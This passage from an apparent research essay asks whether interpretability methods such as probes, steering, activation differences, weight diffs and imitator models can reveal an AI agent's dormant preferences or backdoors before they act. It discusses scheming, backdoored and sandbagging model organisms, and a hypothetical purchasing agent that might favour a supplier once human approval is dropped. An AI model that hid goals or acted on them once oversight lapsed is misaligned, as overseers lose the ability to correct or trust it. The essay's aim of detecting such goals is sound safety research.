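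The network does represent impossible moves in one sense. Taufeeque and colleagues found negative activations where a route would run into a wall. These spread back along the route and cancel the possible pushes that lead up to the wall, so the network uses negative activations both for moves that are impossible and for moves that are not worth making. If the purchasing agent worked like this, an investigator who found a strongly negative value for "sign with B" could not tell from it whether the agent was against signing with B or had only registered that it couldn't.

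Developers often make an action unavailable by masking it. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To mask an action, the program subtracts a huge number from its score before this conversion. Suppose the scores for drafting with A, drafting with B and signing are 2, 1 and 5, and the program masks signing. The probabilities are then e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 for A, 0.27 for B and 0 for signing. If the agent drafts with A and training rewards this, the scores change in proportion to (1 − 0.73, −0.27, 0) = (0.27, −0.27, 0). The score for signing does not change, as *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) shows for masked actions in general, so the network still computes a 5 for it. If the company removes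 the mask, the agent will sign with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e² + e¹) = 0.94, although training never rewarded it for signing.

Here an investigator could find a number for an action the agent has never had available, and that number would correctly predict what the agent does. But it is doubtful that the number is a preference. Like the stray weight in the earlier toy network, it may be an accident of initialisation, and the network could contain it without having computed what signing would lead to.

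The outcome is different if the agent can attempt the action and fail. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), training then lowers the scores of invalid actions and, through shared features, also lowers their scores in unvisited situations where they would be valid. An agent with a "sign" button that always returns an error might therefore learn to avoid signing, while an agent whose button is masked gets no direct training on it. An investigator should find out how the company made signing unavailable before interpreting a low score.

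In one condition of *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) removed the mask after training, much as the company might drop its approval step. But an illegal move in a game, such as walking into a wall, achieves nothing, so removing the mask tests whether the agent still plays well, not which of several new outcomes it prefers.

### Does a planner have to represent its target?

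Since the score for an unavailable action may be an accident, it might be better to look for the outcome the agent is trying to bring about. An approach called objective detection rests on the argument that the network must contain this information. If an agent reliably reaches some outcome in new situations without trial and error, it has to choose its actions before it sees their results, so something in its computation must separate the actions that lead to the outcome from those that don't. This requires information about the outcome, such as where the target is on this particular board. That information should therefore be present where the network selects its actions, while information about things that make no difference to the agent has no reason to be there. A probe might find the information about the outcome at that point in the network.

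*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) reports a result that fits this argument. The researchers painted one random empty square blue in each Sokoban level, which had no effect on the game. The internal activations of an agent of the same general design as Bush's helped somewhat in predicting its next five moves, but not in predicting whether it would step on the blue square. The researchers suggest that the agent may not represent the blue square because it has no effect on reward. This is discouraging for anyone looking for a preference about something that never mattered in training. Prediction was much easier with MuZero, an agent that explicitly searches simulated futures. With access to MuZero's plans, the predictor got all of the next five moves right 87% of the time, compared with 40% without them.

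Even if the argument is right, a probe that finds the target's location has not yet found a goal. The location changes from board to board, so it has to appear in the activations. The agent's preference for targets over blue squares doesn't change, so it may exist only in the weights. Similarly, a probe might find B's offer at the point where the purchasing agent decides what to draft. This would show that the agent considers B's offer, but it presumably considers A's too.

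In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of both Sokoban studies, described another way to look for goals. He reasoned that a planner considers several possible futures, rates how desirable each one is, and acts on the best. Even though researchers might not understand how a very capable network represents those futures or arrives at the ratings, its activations should contain a set of numbers from which it picks the best. Researchers could look for this pattern, catalogue perhaps thousands of instances, and trace them back to whatever produces the ratings. They might also be able to block long-term goals by setting the ratings to zero.

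The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that scored actions don't necessarily reveal a long-term goal, since someone could score actions by whether they involve waving their left arm. Garriga-Alonso replied that networks would probably handle most short-term goals with stored skills, without comparing outcomes explicitly. Unavailable actions are also less likely to be represented, because rating futures a planner can't reach does little to help it choose. Researchers could therefore find the machinery for comparing outcomes in a model that never includes "sign with B" among the options.

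Garriga-Alonso was no longer sure he believed this account. He had come to think scheming, in which an AI hides its intentions to pursue a goal, might be "a lot more reactive". An AI that wants something needs only a short chain of reasoning to conclude that it should look aligned for now, and it might not explicitly evaluate any futures. In that case, he said, the mechanisms he had hoped would reveal scheming might not work. Filan suggested that playing along during training might be simple, but that getting around complicated safeguards later could take a lot of planning, and Garriga-Alonso agreed. This is somewhat reassuring about elaborate plots, but less so about the purchasing agent, which would need only one step to sign with B once the approval rule was gone.

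A network can reach a goal by following learned rules, without representing the goal as something to compare outcomes against. Garriga-Alonso's team also studied a network that solved simple mazes by filling in dead ends. It blocked off every square with walls on three sides, and repeated this until only the path from the agent to the goal was left. This always works in a maze without loops, and the network never compares one possible future with another.

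The Sokoban agent also has a preference of this kind. It lost 0.1 in reward for every step during training, and it generally prefers short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues did not find weaker activations for longer routes, which they would have expected if the activations worked like an ordinary estimate of future reward. Routes grow by a few squares in each round of computation, so a short one usually connects a box to a target first, and the agent tends to take the first route that connects. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The preference is visible in the agent's play and its mechanism is in the weights, but someone looking for a number that represents the penalty for a route would have missed it.

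Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless regard the agent as an example of a network that learned to pursue a goal by internal reasoning. They say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal. Both positions seem reasonable, since a network can plan explicitly in some respects and follow rules in others. Failing to find an explicit target would therefore not rule out a preference, and it would leave open how the agent's rules would apply to a new option.

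### Knowing about an action and weighing it up

Language models have many more concepts than a Sokoban agent, and much less is known about how they choose actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grid mazes towards a goal square. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time. The researchers trained probes to tell from its activations whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small neural network probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11 × 11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps put the agent and the goal in roughly the right places but missed many walls. The maps were also less accurate after the model had reasoned about its next move than before.

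Arghal and colleagues then compared the decoded maps with the model's steps. On average, 82.5% of all steps were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the steps that were mistakes in the real maze. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than the lack of a goal. But the steps fitted the real maze better than the decoded one in nearly every condition. Two of the four directions are often optimal on an open grid, so some mistakes would be optimal by chance even on a wrong map. In the most maze-like grids, which had no loops, 37.4% of mistakes were optimal on the decoded map.

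Another decoder tried to read the model's next ten steps at once. From activations after the model had reasoned, it got the next step right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From activations before the reasoning, it got the first five steps all right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about future steps. But when the researchers changed the activations at a single layer, in the positions where the probes had worked, the model's choices did not change. Interventions had an effect only when they were made at all layers at once and at other positions in the text. The researchers leave open whether the decoded information affects the model's choices, so the evidence that the model uses this information is much weaker than in Sokoban.

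The evidence about options that a language model turns down is weaker still. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a decoder that could read the model's chosen course of action found no detectable additional signal for the course it had not chosen. This result is exploratory and covers only one kind of decoder. If language models suppress losing options as quickly as the Sokoban agent does, the decoder may also have been applied too late to detect them. A positive result could also easily mislead. In another comparison in the same study, a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice, but no activations, scored 0.195, while the probe scored 0.020.

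Pretraining gives a language model concepts of many actions it can't take, such as signing treaties or landing on the moon. A feature for signing contracts might be active when the purchasing agent reads a court report, summarises a novel about a corrupt buyer, or processes its own instructions about approval. Finding the feature would show that the agent has the concept of signing, but not that it has ever evaluated signing as an option for itself.

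Probe results can reflect mere correlations here too. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that incentives and choices tend to go together in games, so their activation patterns will be somewhat aligned even if the network has no shared representation for them.

People can understand an option without treating it as their own. A novelist can work out how a bank robber would weigh the money against the risk of prison without considering a robbery herself. For the purchasing agent to evaluate signing as its own option, its concept of signing would have to be connected to its role, to some estimate of the consequences, and to whatever it uses to choose between actions.

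Such connections may form without anyone intending them. Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing in some of their mazes. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps went towards it. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, an association from training influenced the model's choices once a key was within reach. Someone examining the model beforehand could probably have found the concept of a key and its association with progress, but it is much less clear how they could have predicted that the model would make a detour for a useless key.

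### What an investigator would have to find

To show that the purchasing agent already has a preference about signing, an investigator would first need to distinguish how it represents its own options from how it represents other people's. She could compare its activations when it reads about another buyer choosing between A and B with those when it considers what it would sign itself. She would look for a state that feeds into the agent's own decisions, not one it uses equally for every buyer. That state should also respond to consequences. If B raises its price from 130 to 200, or no longer needs the contract because it has found another customer, the value the agent places on signing with B should fall, although its concept of signing stays the same.

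The agent's knowledge that it can't sign could also remove the difference between its scores for A and B. In the earlier example, the agent that cared about suppliers' survival scored signing with A at −100 and signing with B at −90. If the network applies the approval rule by subtracting 1,000 from the score of every forbidden action, the scores become −1,100 and −1,090. Both look like firm refusals, but B is still ahead by 10. If the network instead replaces the score of every forbidden action with −1,000, or never scores forbidden actions at all, there is no difference to see, and the investigator can find it only by getting the network to compute the scores as if the rule had gone. None of these experiments shows which of the three a language model does.

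Finally, the state would have to affect what the agent chooses. Bush and colleagues could steer the Sokoban agent and watch it take another path. While the purchasing agent is unable to sign contracts, an investigator can't observe whether steering changes which one it signs. The investigator would have to steer its everyday decisions instead, such as when to pay an invoice.

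## Can preferences over familiar options be read off and extended to options never offered?

An investigator can learn about signing from an agent's everyday decisions, such as when to pay an invoice, only if the same preferences govern both. An untested implication is the best case for her, because the goal behind it already guides the agent's choices among the options it has. She can measure the agent's preferences among those options, then infer what they imply for options it has never had. Researchers have made good progress on measuring preferences, but the inference is much harder to test.

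### Turning choices into numbers

Suppose the agent often has two jobs waiting and can choose which to do first. Out of 100 such choices, it compares quotes before chasing a late delivery 73 times. Out of another 100, it chases the delivery before writing a letter of complaint 88 times. A simple model of these choices gives every job i a number u_i, its utility, and assumes that

P(i before j) = e^(u_i) / (e^(u_i) + e^(u_j)).

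Rearranging this gives u_i − u_j = ln(P / (1 − P)). The first gap is ln(73/27), or about 1, and the second is ln(88/12), or about 2. If the letter has a utility of 0, the delivery has about 2 and the quotes have about 3. The agent has never had to choose between the quotes and the letter, but the model predicts that it would start with the quotes in e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%, of cases.

The zero point is arbitrary, since adding 50 to all three utilities would leave every prediction the same. Utilities fitted to forced choices therefore rank the options but don't show whether the agent would rather do none of them. The purchasing agent, for example, might respond to its new freedom by asking the manager anyway, so the investigator would have to include that as an option.

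A probe can also predict choices about jobs that appeared in no comparison. Suppose the activations are (0, 1) for the letter, (1, 2) for the delivery and (3, 1) for the quotes. The formula u = x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives the right utilities, 0, 2 and 3. A new job, translating a supplier's brochure, produces the activation (2, 0), so its predicted utility is 1. The prediction is that the agent will do it before the letter 73% of the time and before the delivery 27% of the time.

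The formula fits perfectly, but a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three points. Researchers can find out whether it is right about the brochure only by testing it on tasks they kept out of the fitting.

### A preference vector in two language models

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues did this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) with Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, two language models with public weights. They collected 6,000 tasks from five public datasets, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed a model two tasks at a time, in random order, and let it choose which to complete. They then used a close variant of the formula above to estimate a utility for each task from these choices.

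They then gave the model each task by itself and recorded its activations at the marker that ends the user's message. They trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from these activations, and they call the probe's weights the preference vector.

Gemma's activations at that point consist of 5,376 numbers, and the researchers fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks. With more numbers than tasks, a linear probe could match the utilities perfectly even if they were random. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and chose the strength of the penalty using another 1,000 tasks. On the last 1,000 tasks, kept for testing, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect.

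They also sorted the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe on 13 and predicted the utilities in the one they had left out. Repeating this for every topic gave correlations of about 0.83 on Gemma and 0.87 on Qwen. These figures slightly overstate how well the probe ranks tasks within a new topic, because the researchers pooled the predictions from all topics before calculating the correlation. Correctly predicting that harmful requests as a group score low, for example, also raised the correlation. Still, a probe that had only memorised which topics the model likes would have had no basis for predicting utilities in a topic left out of the fitting.

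The probe might predict the model's preferences only by detecting what a task is about, if the model tends to like certain kinds of content. To test this, Gilg and colleagues fitted a second probe to the same utilities, replacing the model's activations with the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into numbers summarising its content. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both predicted the utilities better than this one did, and by a wider margin on topics left out of the fitting. The preference vector is therefore unlikely to capture only the content that an ordinary encoder captures. But this doesn't prove that the vector measures how much the model likes a task, because Gemma's activations might simply describe the tasks in more useful detail.

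The better evidence comes from keeping the task the same and changing what the model is told it likes. When the researchers added "you adore cheese" or its opposite to the prompt, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed along with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. They also tried prompts with conflicting preferences, such as a love of cheese and a dislike of mathematics, followed by a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't specify which preference is stronger, but changes in the probe's scores still followed the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88.

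### Does the model use what the probe reads?

The researchers steered Gemma's choices between two tasks by adding the preference vector to the activations over the text of one task and subtracting it over the text of the other. As they went from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one, the share of answers that chose the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, and steering worked even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. They settled the range of strengths after looking at the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but that can hardly explain such a large swing.

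Steering worked best at layer 23, whereas the probe predicted utilities best at layer 32. In a related experiment, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another at the marker that ends the user's message. Doing this between layers 28 and 34 often reversed the model's choice. From layer 35 on, it had almost no effect, although a probe could still read the preference there. A probe that reads a preference accurately from a late layer may therefore be detecting a choice the model has already made.

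The model's choices also depend on more than this vector. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs. They think the simplest explanation is that the computation is spread over enough other directions that the model can choose without this one. That is a weakness for predicting new kinds of choice. The vector tracks choices on ordinary tasks, but an unfamiliar option might change the activations along the other directions without changing them along the vector.

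So far, the causal evidence comes only from Gemma, because steering barely worked on Qwen. The largest swing on Qwen was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, even though the probe was more accurate on Qwen. Increasing the steering strength up to fortyfold didn't help much. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network and may need another way of steering.

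### Whose preference is it?

A language model can write as different personas with different preferences. Its usual persona is the helpful assistant, but Gilg and colleagues also prompted Gemma to be Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and inserted responses that fulfilled the requests, as if the model had written them. At the end of the response, the probe's score was on average 4.52 lower for the harmful version when the persona was the assistant, but 1.15 higher when it was Kross. The text encoder's probe, applied to the same conversations, scored the harmful versions lower for both personas, by 3.23 for the assistant and 1.01 for Kross.

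So a probe fitted only to the assistant's choices appears to read how good a task is for whichever character is active. However, on Qwen, and at the end of the user's message on both models, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but did not reverse.

The same pattern appeared in the utilities. Kross's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have had about the same correlation with his. The probe trained on the assistant reached +0.24. That is too weak to predict Kross's choices well, but it suggests that the two characters share some of the machinery behind their preferences. Gilg and colleagues compared seven personas in this way, and in every pairing the probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the similarity of their utilities would suggest.

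This sharing may not hold when the character is trained into the weights instead of set by the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist and found that the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, while a probe fitted to the sadist itself reached 0.71. In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's probe did work to some extent on versions fine-tuned to have other characters. Nobody yet knows why the results differ.

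The company's investigator can fit a probe to the purchasing agent itself, so she needn't worry about transfer from another model. But she can fit it only to the character that drafts contracts for approval. In the experiments by Betley and colleagues, an unfamiliar cue was enough to switch a model from benevolent aims to malevolent ones. If the end of the approval rule worked as such a cue, her scores would describe a character that no longer controlled the agent. She could run the agent on a memo announcing the change and read the probe again. If the new character used the same vector, the probe would pick up its preferences. If it resembled the fine-tuned sadist, the probe would still produce scores, but they would mean very little.

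### Preferences read while nobody is choosing

Gilg and colleagues recorded the activations when the model had only one task in front of it, so the probe predicts choices from states that arise when the model isn't comparing anything. Economists have tried something similar with people. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014), Smith, Bernheim and colleagues investigated whether researchers can infer what people would choose from how their brains respond to the options when they aren't making a decision. They had in mind cases where data on actual choices are missing or too limited for the usual methods. They concluded that brain activity can reveal such preferences.

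Economists used to explain choices by the values people place on goods, but they could measure those values only from the choices, so the explanation risked being circular. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, brain recordings can help avoid this problem. If the activity of a group of neurons reliably follows the values measured from choices, researchers can use that activity as a separate measure of value. Similarly, Gilg and colleagues had to fit the preference vector to choices, but could then use it to score a task that the model had never compared with anything.

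A network is in some ways easier to study than a brain, because researchers can record every activation exactly and run the same prompt as often as they like, while measurements of brain activity are noisy. But the human case is less extreme than the purchasing agent's. A woman who looks at a picture of an apple in a brain scanner without being asked to choose has still bought, eaten and refused apples for years, and her brain can draw on that experience. The agent has seen thousands of contracts but has never been able to sign one and find out what happens afterwards.

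### An option that changes what the agent can do

A model that has chosen between poems and proofs faces much the same kind of choice when it first gets a request for a recipe. The topic is new, but the model is still deciding which text to write for a user. All the options in Gilg and colleagues' comparisons were ordinary tasks of this sort. Signing an unapproved contract is a different kind of choice because it binds the company, the manager doesn't see the contract first, and the agent may not be able to undo it.

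There are still good reasons to expect the agent's preferences to extend to new options. An agent that has to compare many unlike things can do so more easily on a common scale, and a new option then only needs a place on that scale. Some of the results on Gemma fit this account. The researchers fitted the probe to choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones, and steering with it changed other kinds of decisions. In one scenario, a finance chief wants help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced takeover. When the researchers steered positively on the incriminating passage, the model became less likely to raise the ethical problem. When they steered negatively on the matching passage in harmless versions of such scenarios, it invented ethical problems in 49% of cases. The vector evidently affects more than choices between pairs of tasks,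 although raising a concern was already an option for the model.

If the purchasing agent has a common scale, the investigator could use invoices to predict the first free contract. In the earlier example, the agent spent 10 on early payment to save a supplier. A reading of 40 for the supplier's survival implied that the agent would also pay 30 more to sign with B.

But the calculation assumes that a cost of 30 counts three times as much as a cost of 10, that a supplier's survival is worth as much in a contract as in an invoice, and that nothing else about signing matters to the agent. The agent might dislike commitments it can't undo, or enjoy having the last word, and its handling of invoices could not have revealed either preference.

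The way the probe is fitted makes this worse. Suppose a third activation, x₃, is 1 when nobody has to approve the decision and 0 in all the data the investigator can collect about the agent's own decisions. Like the unused weight in the earlier toy network, the probe's weight on x₃ then has no effect on the fit, and the ridge penalty sets it to exactly 0. If freedom from approval made the agent like B much more, the probe's scores would stay the same. This problem can also arise in real networks. In Gemma, 4,000 tasks can differ from one another along at most 3,999 directions, so the fitting data contain no information about at least 1,377 of the 5,376 directions. A new kind of option might not use any of those, but the test on the last 1,000 tasks can't show whether it would.

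The agent may also fail to apply its preference to the new situation. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how a small model, Qwen3-4B, chooses between sooner and later rewards. They traced this preference to particular layers, and steering at those layers multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. When the question mentioned no deadline, swapping the order of the options did not change the model's preference.

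They then added deadlines. The model could have $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, but the deadline was one to five years away, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option came first. Nobody could have predicted this from even a perfect measurement of its patience on questions without a deadline. The model may have failed mainly because it wasn't competent enough, since a few leading commercial models, out of 29 others, chose sensibly in at least 95% of cases. An agent that can run a company's purchasing is probably more like those few, so its preferences may extend to new options more predictably.

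If the network takes the agent's new freedom into account before it forms an overall evaluation, and the probe reads that evaluation, the score will reflect the effect of x₃. If the freedom affects the choice by some other route, the probe will miss it. Researchers could study this with harmless options. For example, they could fit a preference vector to a model that can only write text, record the vector's scores for actions that need a tool, and then give the model the tool. Gilg and colleagues ran no experiments of this kind, so the accuracy they report for new tasks may not extend to new powers.

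## Does a dormant goal leave a mark in the weights or in ordinary processing?

If the purchasing agent's preference for B is dormant, a probe fitted to its everyday choices will miss it, and an auditor could run the agent on millions of documents without triggering it. Guessing the trigger is hopeless in general because there are too many possibilities. A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows 2.5 billion two-token cues. At a thousand tries a second, testing them all would take about a month, and testing every three-token cue would take about 4,000 years.

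The company is better placed because it already suspects that ending the approval rule could activate the goal. But the agent might ignore a memo about the rule and react only when a supplier confirms its first unapproved order. Some probes fire when the trigger is present, but the auditor can't be sure that her tests include it.

Several groups have therefore developed methods to detect hidden behaviour before it appears, by looking for marks that training left in the weights or in how the model processes ordinary text. Most of their test cases are backdoors, in which a trigger in the prompt switches on some unusual behaviour. A backdoor doesn't show in behaviour on ordinary inputs, and neither would a dormant goal, but many backdoors are closer to reflexes than to goals.

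### A shift that shows on unrelated text

Suppose the company fine-tuned its agent on supplier contracts and wants to know what else this changed. It runs the old and new versions on a soup recipe, a football report and a weather forecast. At one layer, the old version produces the activations (1, 4), (5, 2) and (3, 0), and the new version produces (2, 4), (6, 3) and (4, −1). The differences are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), which average to (1, 0). The changes in the second number depended on the text and cancelled out in the average. The first number rose by 1 every time, so fine-tuning shifted the activations in that direction regardless of the text.

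Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such shifts using 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' middle-layer activations, separately for each of the first five tokens. To interpret a shift, they fed it straight into the network's last step, which converts activations into scores for the next token. They also inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat the word it has just seen, and recorded which word came out. Finally, they steered the fine-tuned model with a scaled-up version of the shift and read its answers.

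One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. On unrelated text, the shift still gave the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the joke mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". So the method can reveal a preference that someone reading the training data would miss. But there was only one such model, and its preference was not dormant, since it reliably favours cats when asked.

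The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights). Most had learned false facts from invented documents. Others gave bad advice or played a guessing game with a secret word. The researchers gave the readings to an AI agent built on GPT-5. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned versions of the model. It had to describe what the fine-tuning was for, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. The agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the models and at least 4 on 30%. The best agent without the readings reached those scores on 39% and 1% of the models, even though it could send 50 prompts.

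A grade of 2 required only identifying the general topic, such as baking for a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes. The readings reliably revealed the subject of the training, but less often what the model had learned about it. Knowing only that its agent's training had something to do with suppliers would not help the purchasing company much.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether a behaviour that depends on a trigger leaves a trace when the trigger is absent. They trained a model to mention whales whenever the prompt contained a certain code. It did so in 94% of its answers to prompts with the code and in none of its answers to prompts without it. But fine-tuning had also raised the score of "whale" as a possible next word on ordinary text, often enough that it ranked first among 72,558 words when the researchers compared the model's outputs with those of the original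 model. A behaviour can therefore leave a trace in ordinary processing even if it never appears in ordinary answers.

Another of their models took a negative view of Elon Musk in every test prompt about him. This is closer to an agent that favours B, because the model has learned an attitude towards somebody, not just a topic. The researchers listed 12 words of negative judgement typical of its answers. The highest-ranked of these words came 116th when they compared outputs, and 2,209th when they fed the shift in activations into the network's last step. An attitude that no single word names seems to be much harder to detect from how a model processes ordinary text.

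Minder and colleagues also investigated why the traces exist. In three of the models trained on false facts, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the shift with the corresponding part from the original model. All three then predicted their fine-tuning texts less well, but two predicted ordinary text better, and the result for the third was unclear. The shift therefore looks like overfitting. The fine-tuning texts all shared a subject, so the network could reduce its loss by shifting its activations towards that subject on all text, even where the subject was irrelevant.

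If this is right, training on more varied material should leave less of a trace. When the researchers mixed unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data, one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of the two, the GPT-5 agents no longer averaged more than 2 in any setting. The mixing also made one model absorb the false facts less well, but it affected the other two much less, so a model can keep most of what it has learned while the readable trace largely disappears. The researchers found little or no trace in models that had gone through ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

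The researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models that acquire a tendency during broad training. This concern applies well beyond their own method, because narrow fine-tuning is a common way to make model organisms. A detection tool that succeeds on such a model may have picked up a side effect of the fine-tuning. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns the intended behaviour, and remain optimistic that better model organisms are possible.

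### Teaching a second model the ordinary part

Averages over unrelated text can't reveal a computation that stays off on all of that text and leaves no general lean. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look instead for inputs on which a suspect model does something that its ordinary processing would not lead one to expect. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Let s_l(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l on prompt x, and r_l(x) those of the imitator. Training adjusts the imitator's weights to minimise the average over the harmless prompts of

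Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖².

The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are.

One of their suspect models quotes Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. In a toy version, x₁ is how much a prompt is about cooking, x₂ is how strongly it expresses love for Harry Potter, and the suspect computes 2x₁ + 5x₂. The public model starts out computing x₁ and is trained to imitate the suspect on harmless prompts. None of these prompts expresses love for Harry Potter, so x₂ is always 0, and the public model learns to compute 2x₁ without the 5x₂ term. On a question about cake (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0), both models output 2. On a declaration of love for Harry Potter (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1), the suspect outputs 5 and the public model outputs 0. On a prompt that merely mentions Hogwarts, x₂ might be 0.4, and the outputs differ by 2. The auditor can therefore notice something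 odd without hitting the exact trigger, as long as some of her prompts come close.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, half of them made by other researchers. One deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests unless given a password, and one had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The last two were Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, Chinese models that may censor political topics. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts without being told that any triggers existed. Most groups covered ordinary requests, but the researchers had specified a few close to a trigger. They used the same groups for every suspect and ranked the groups by mismatch.

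The relevant groups ranked well above chance for all eight backdoors. On the Harry Potter suspect, prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts expressing obsession with some fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Prompts with the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above it, depending on the suspect, and always higher than prompts that narrowly missed the trigger. The researchers also tracked the Harry Potter backdoor during training. After a few dozen steps, the backdoor still often misfired, but the mismatch was already among the top 5% of groups. The method may therefore detect a tendency before that tendency reliably affects behaviour.

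The signal was weakest for censorship. Prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above the harmless average on Qwen2.5 but only 0.85 above it on DeepSeek, where no relevant group was among the ten highest. These were the only two suspects not built as test cases. Two models are too few to settle anything, but the result fits the worry that model organisms are easier to detect than tendencies that arise in normal development. Haselhorst and colleagues also ask readers to discount their success with the coding cheat. Its last training used almost entirely prompts about grading, so the large mismatch on such prompts may reflect that training rather than a disposition to cheat.

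An auditor who doesn't know an arbitrary string of characters has little chance of getting close to it, because it has no near neighbours. The purchasing agent is an easier case, since memos about holiday cover for the manager, higher spending limits or emergency orders all resemble a memo that ends the approval rule. The company could train an imitator on the archive of approved contracts and compare it with the agent on such memos. But a large mismatch would show only that the agent computes something there that the approved contracts don't explain. This might be a preference for B or extra caution about signing anything, so the method can rank inputs but can't show what the agent would do with them.

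Comparing the agent with an imitator also works only for goals that really are dormant. If the agent already favoured B in small ways while drafting ordinary contracts, the imitator would learn to do the same, and the mismatch would disappear. The comparison might also miss an untested implication of a goal the agent already acts on. An imitator that had learned the agent's concern for struggling suppliers from its invoices might extend that concern to contract signatures, just as the agent would.

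### Reading the change in the weights

Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning can show a change even without an input that triggers it. Suppose one layer of the agent receives two numbers. The first is 1 if nobody has to approve the contract and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the supplier is a long-standing one and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning changed the layer's weights by a matrix ΔW with the rows (0, 0) and (3, 0). If the supplier is long-standing and someone has to approve the contract, the input is (0, 1), and the change adds (0, 0) to the output. If nobody has to approve it, the input is (1, 1), and the change adds (0, 3). Comparing the layer's outputs only on contracts that need approval would therefore show no difference, but comparing the weights would show the 3.

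In a real network, ΔW has millions of entries, few of them exactly 0. Researchers can break it into simpler parts with a standard tool called the singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called a singular value. When the input matches v, the change adds the direction u in proportion to σ. The toy matrix has only one part, with v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and σ = 3. Here v corresponds to waived approval, and u is whatever the layer now does in response.

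Petrowitsch and colleagues took the four output directions with the largest singular values from two matrices in each layer. They used a matrix fitted on ordinary text to estimate what each direction would become by the network's last layer, then converted the result into a ranked list of words. They did this for five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters, including variants and different training methods. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten. The exception was the standard version of the Musk model, where the highest-ranked word of negative judgement came 20th, still far higher than in the comparisons on ordinary text.

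These ranks are useful only for comparing methods, because finding them requires knowing which words to look for. The top ten words for the whale model were "whale" and nine others such as "the", "for" and "who". "Whale" stands out in that list, but "supplier" would not stand out in a list for the purchasing agent.

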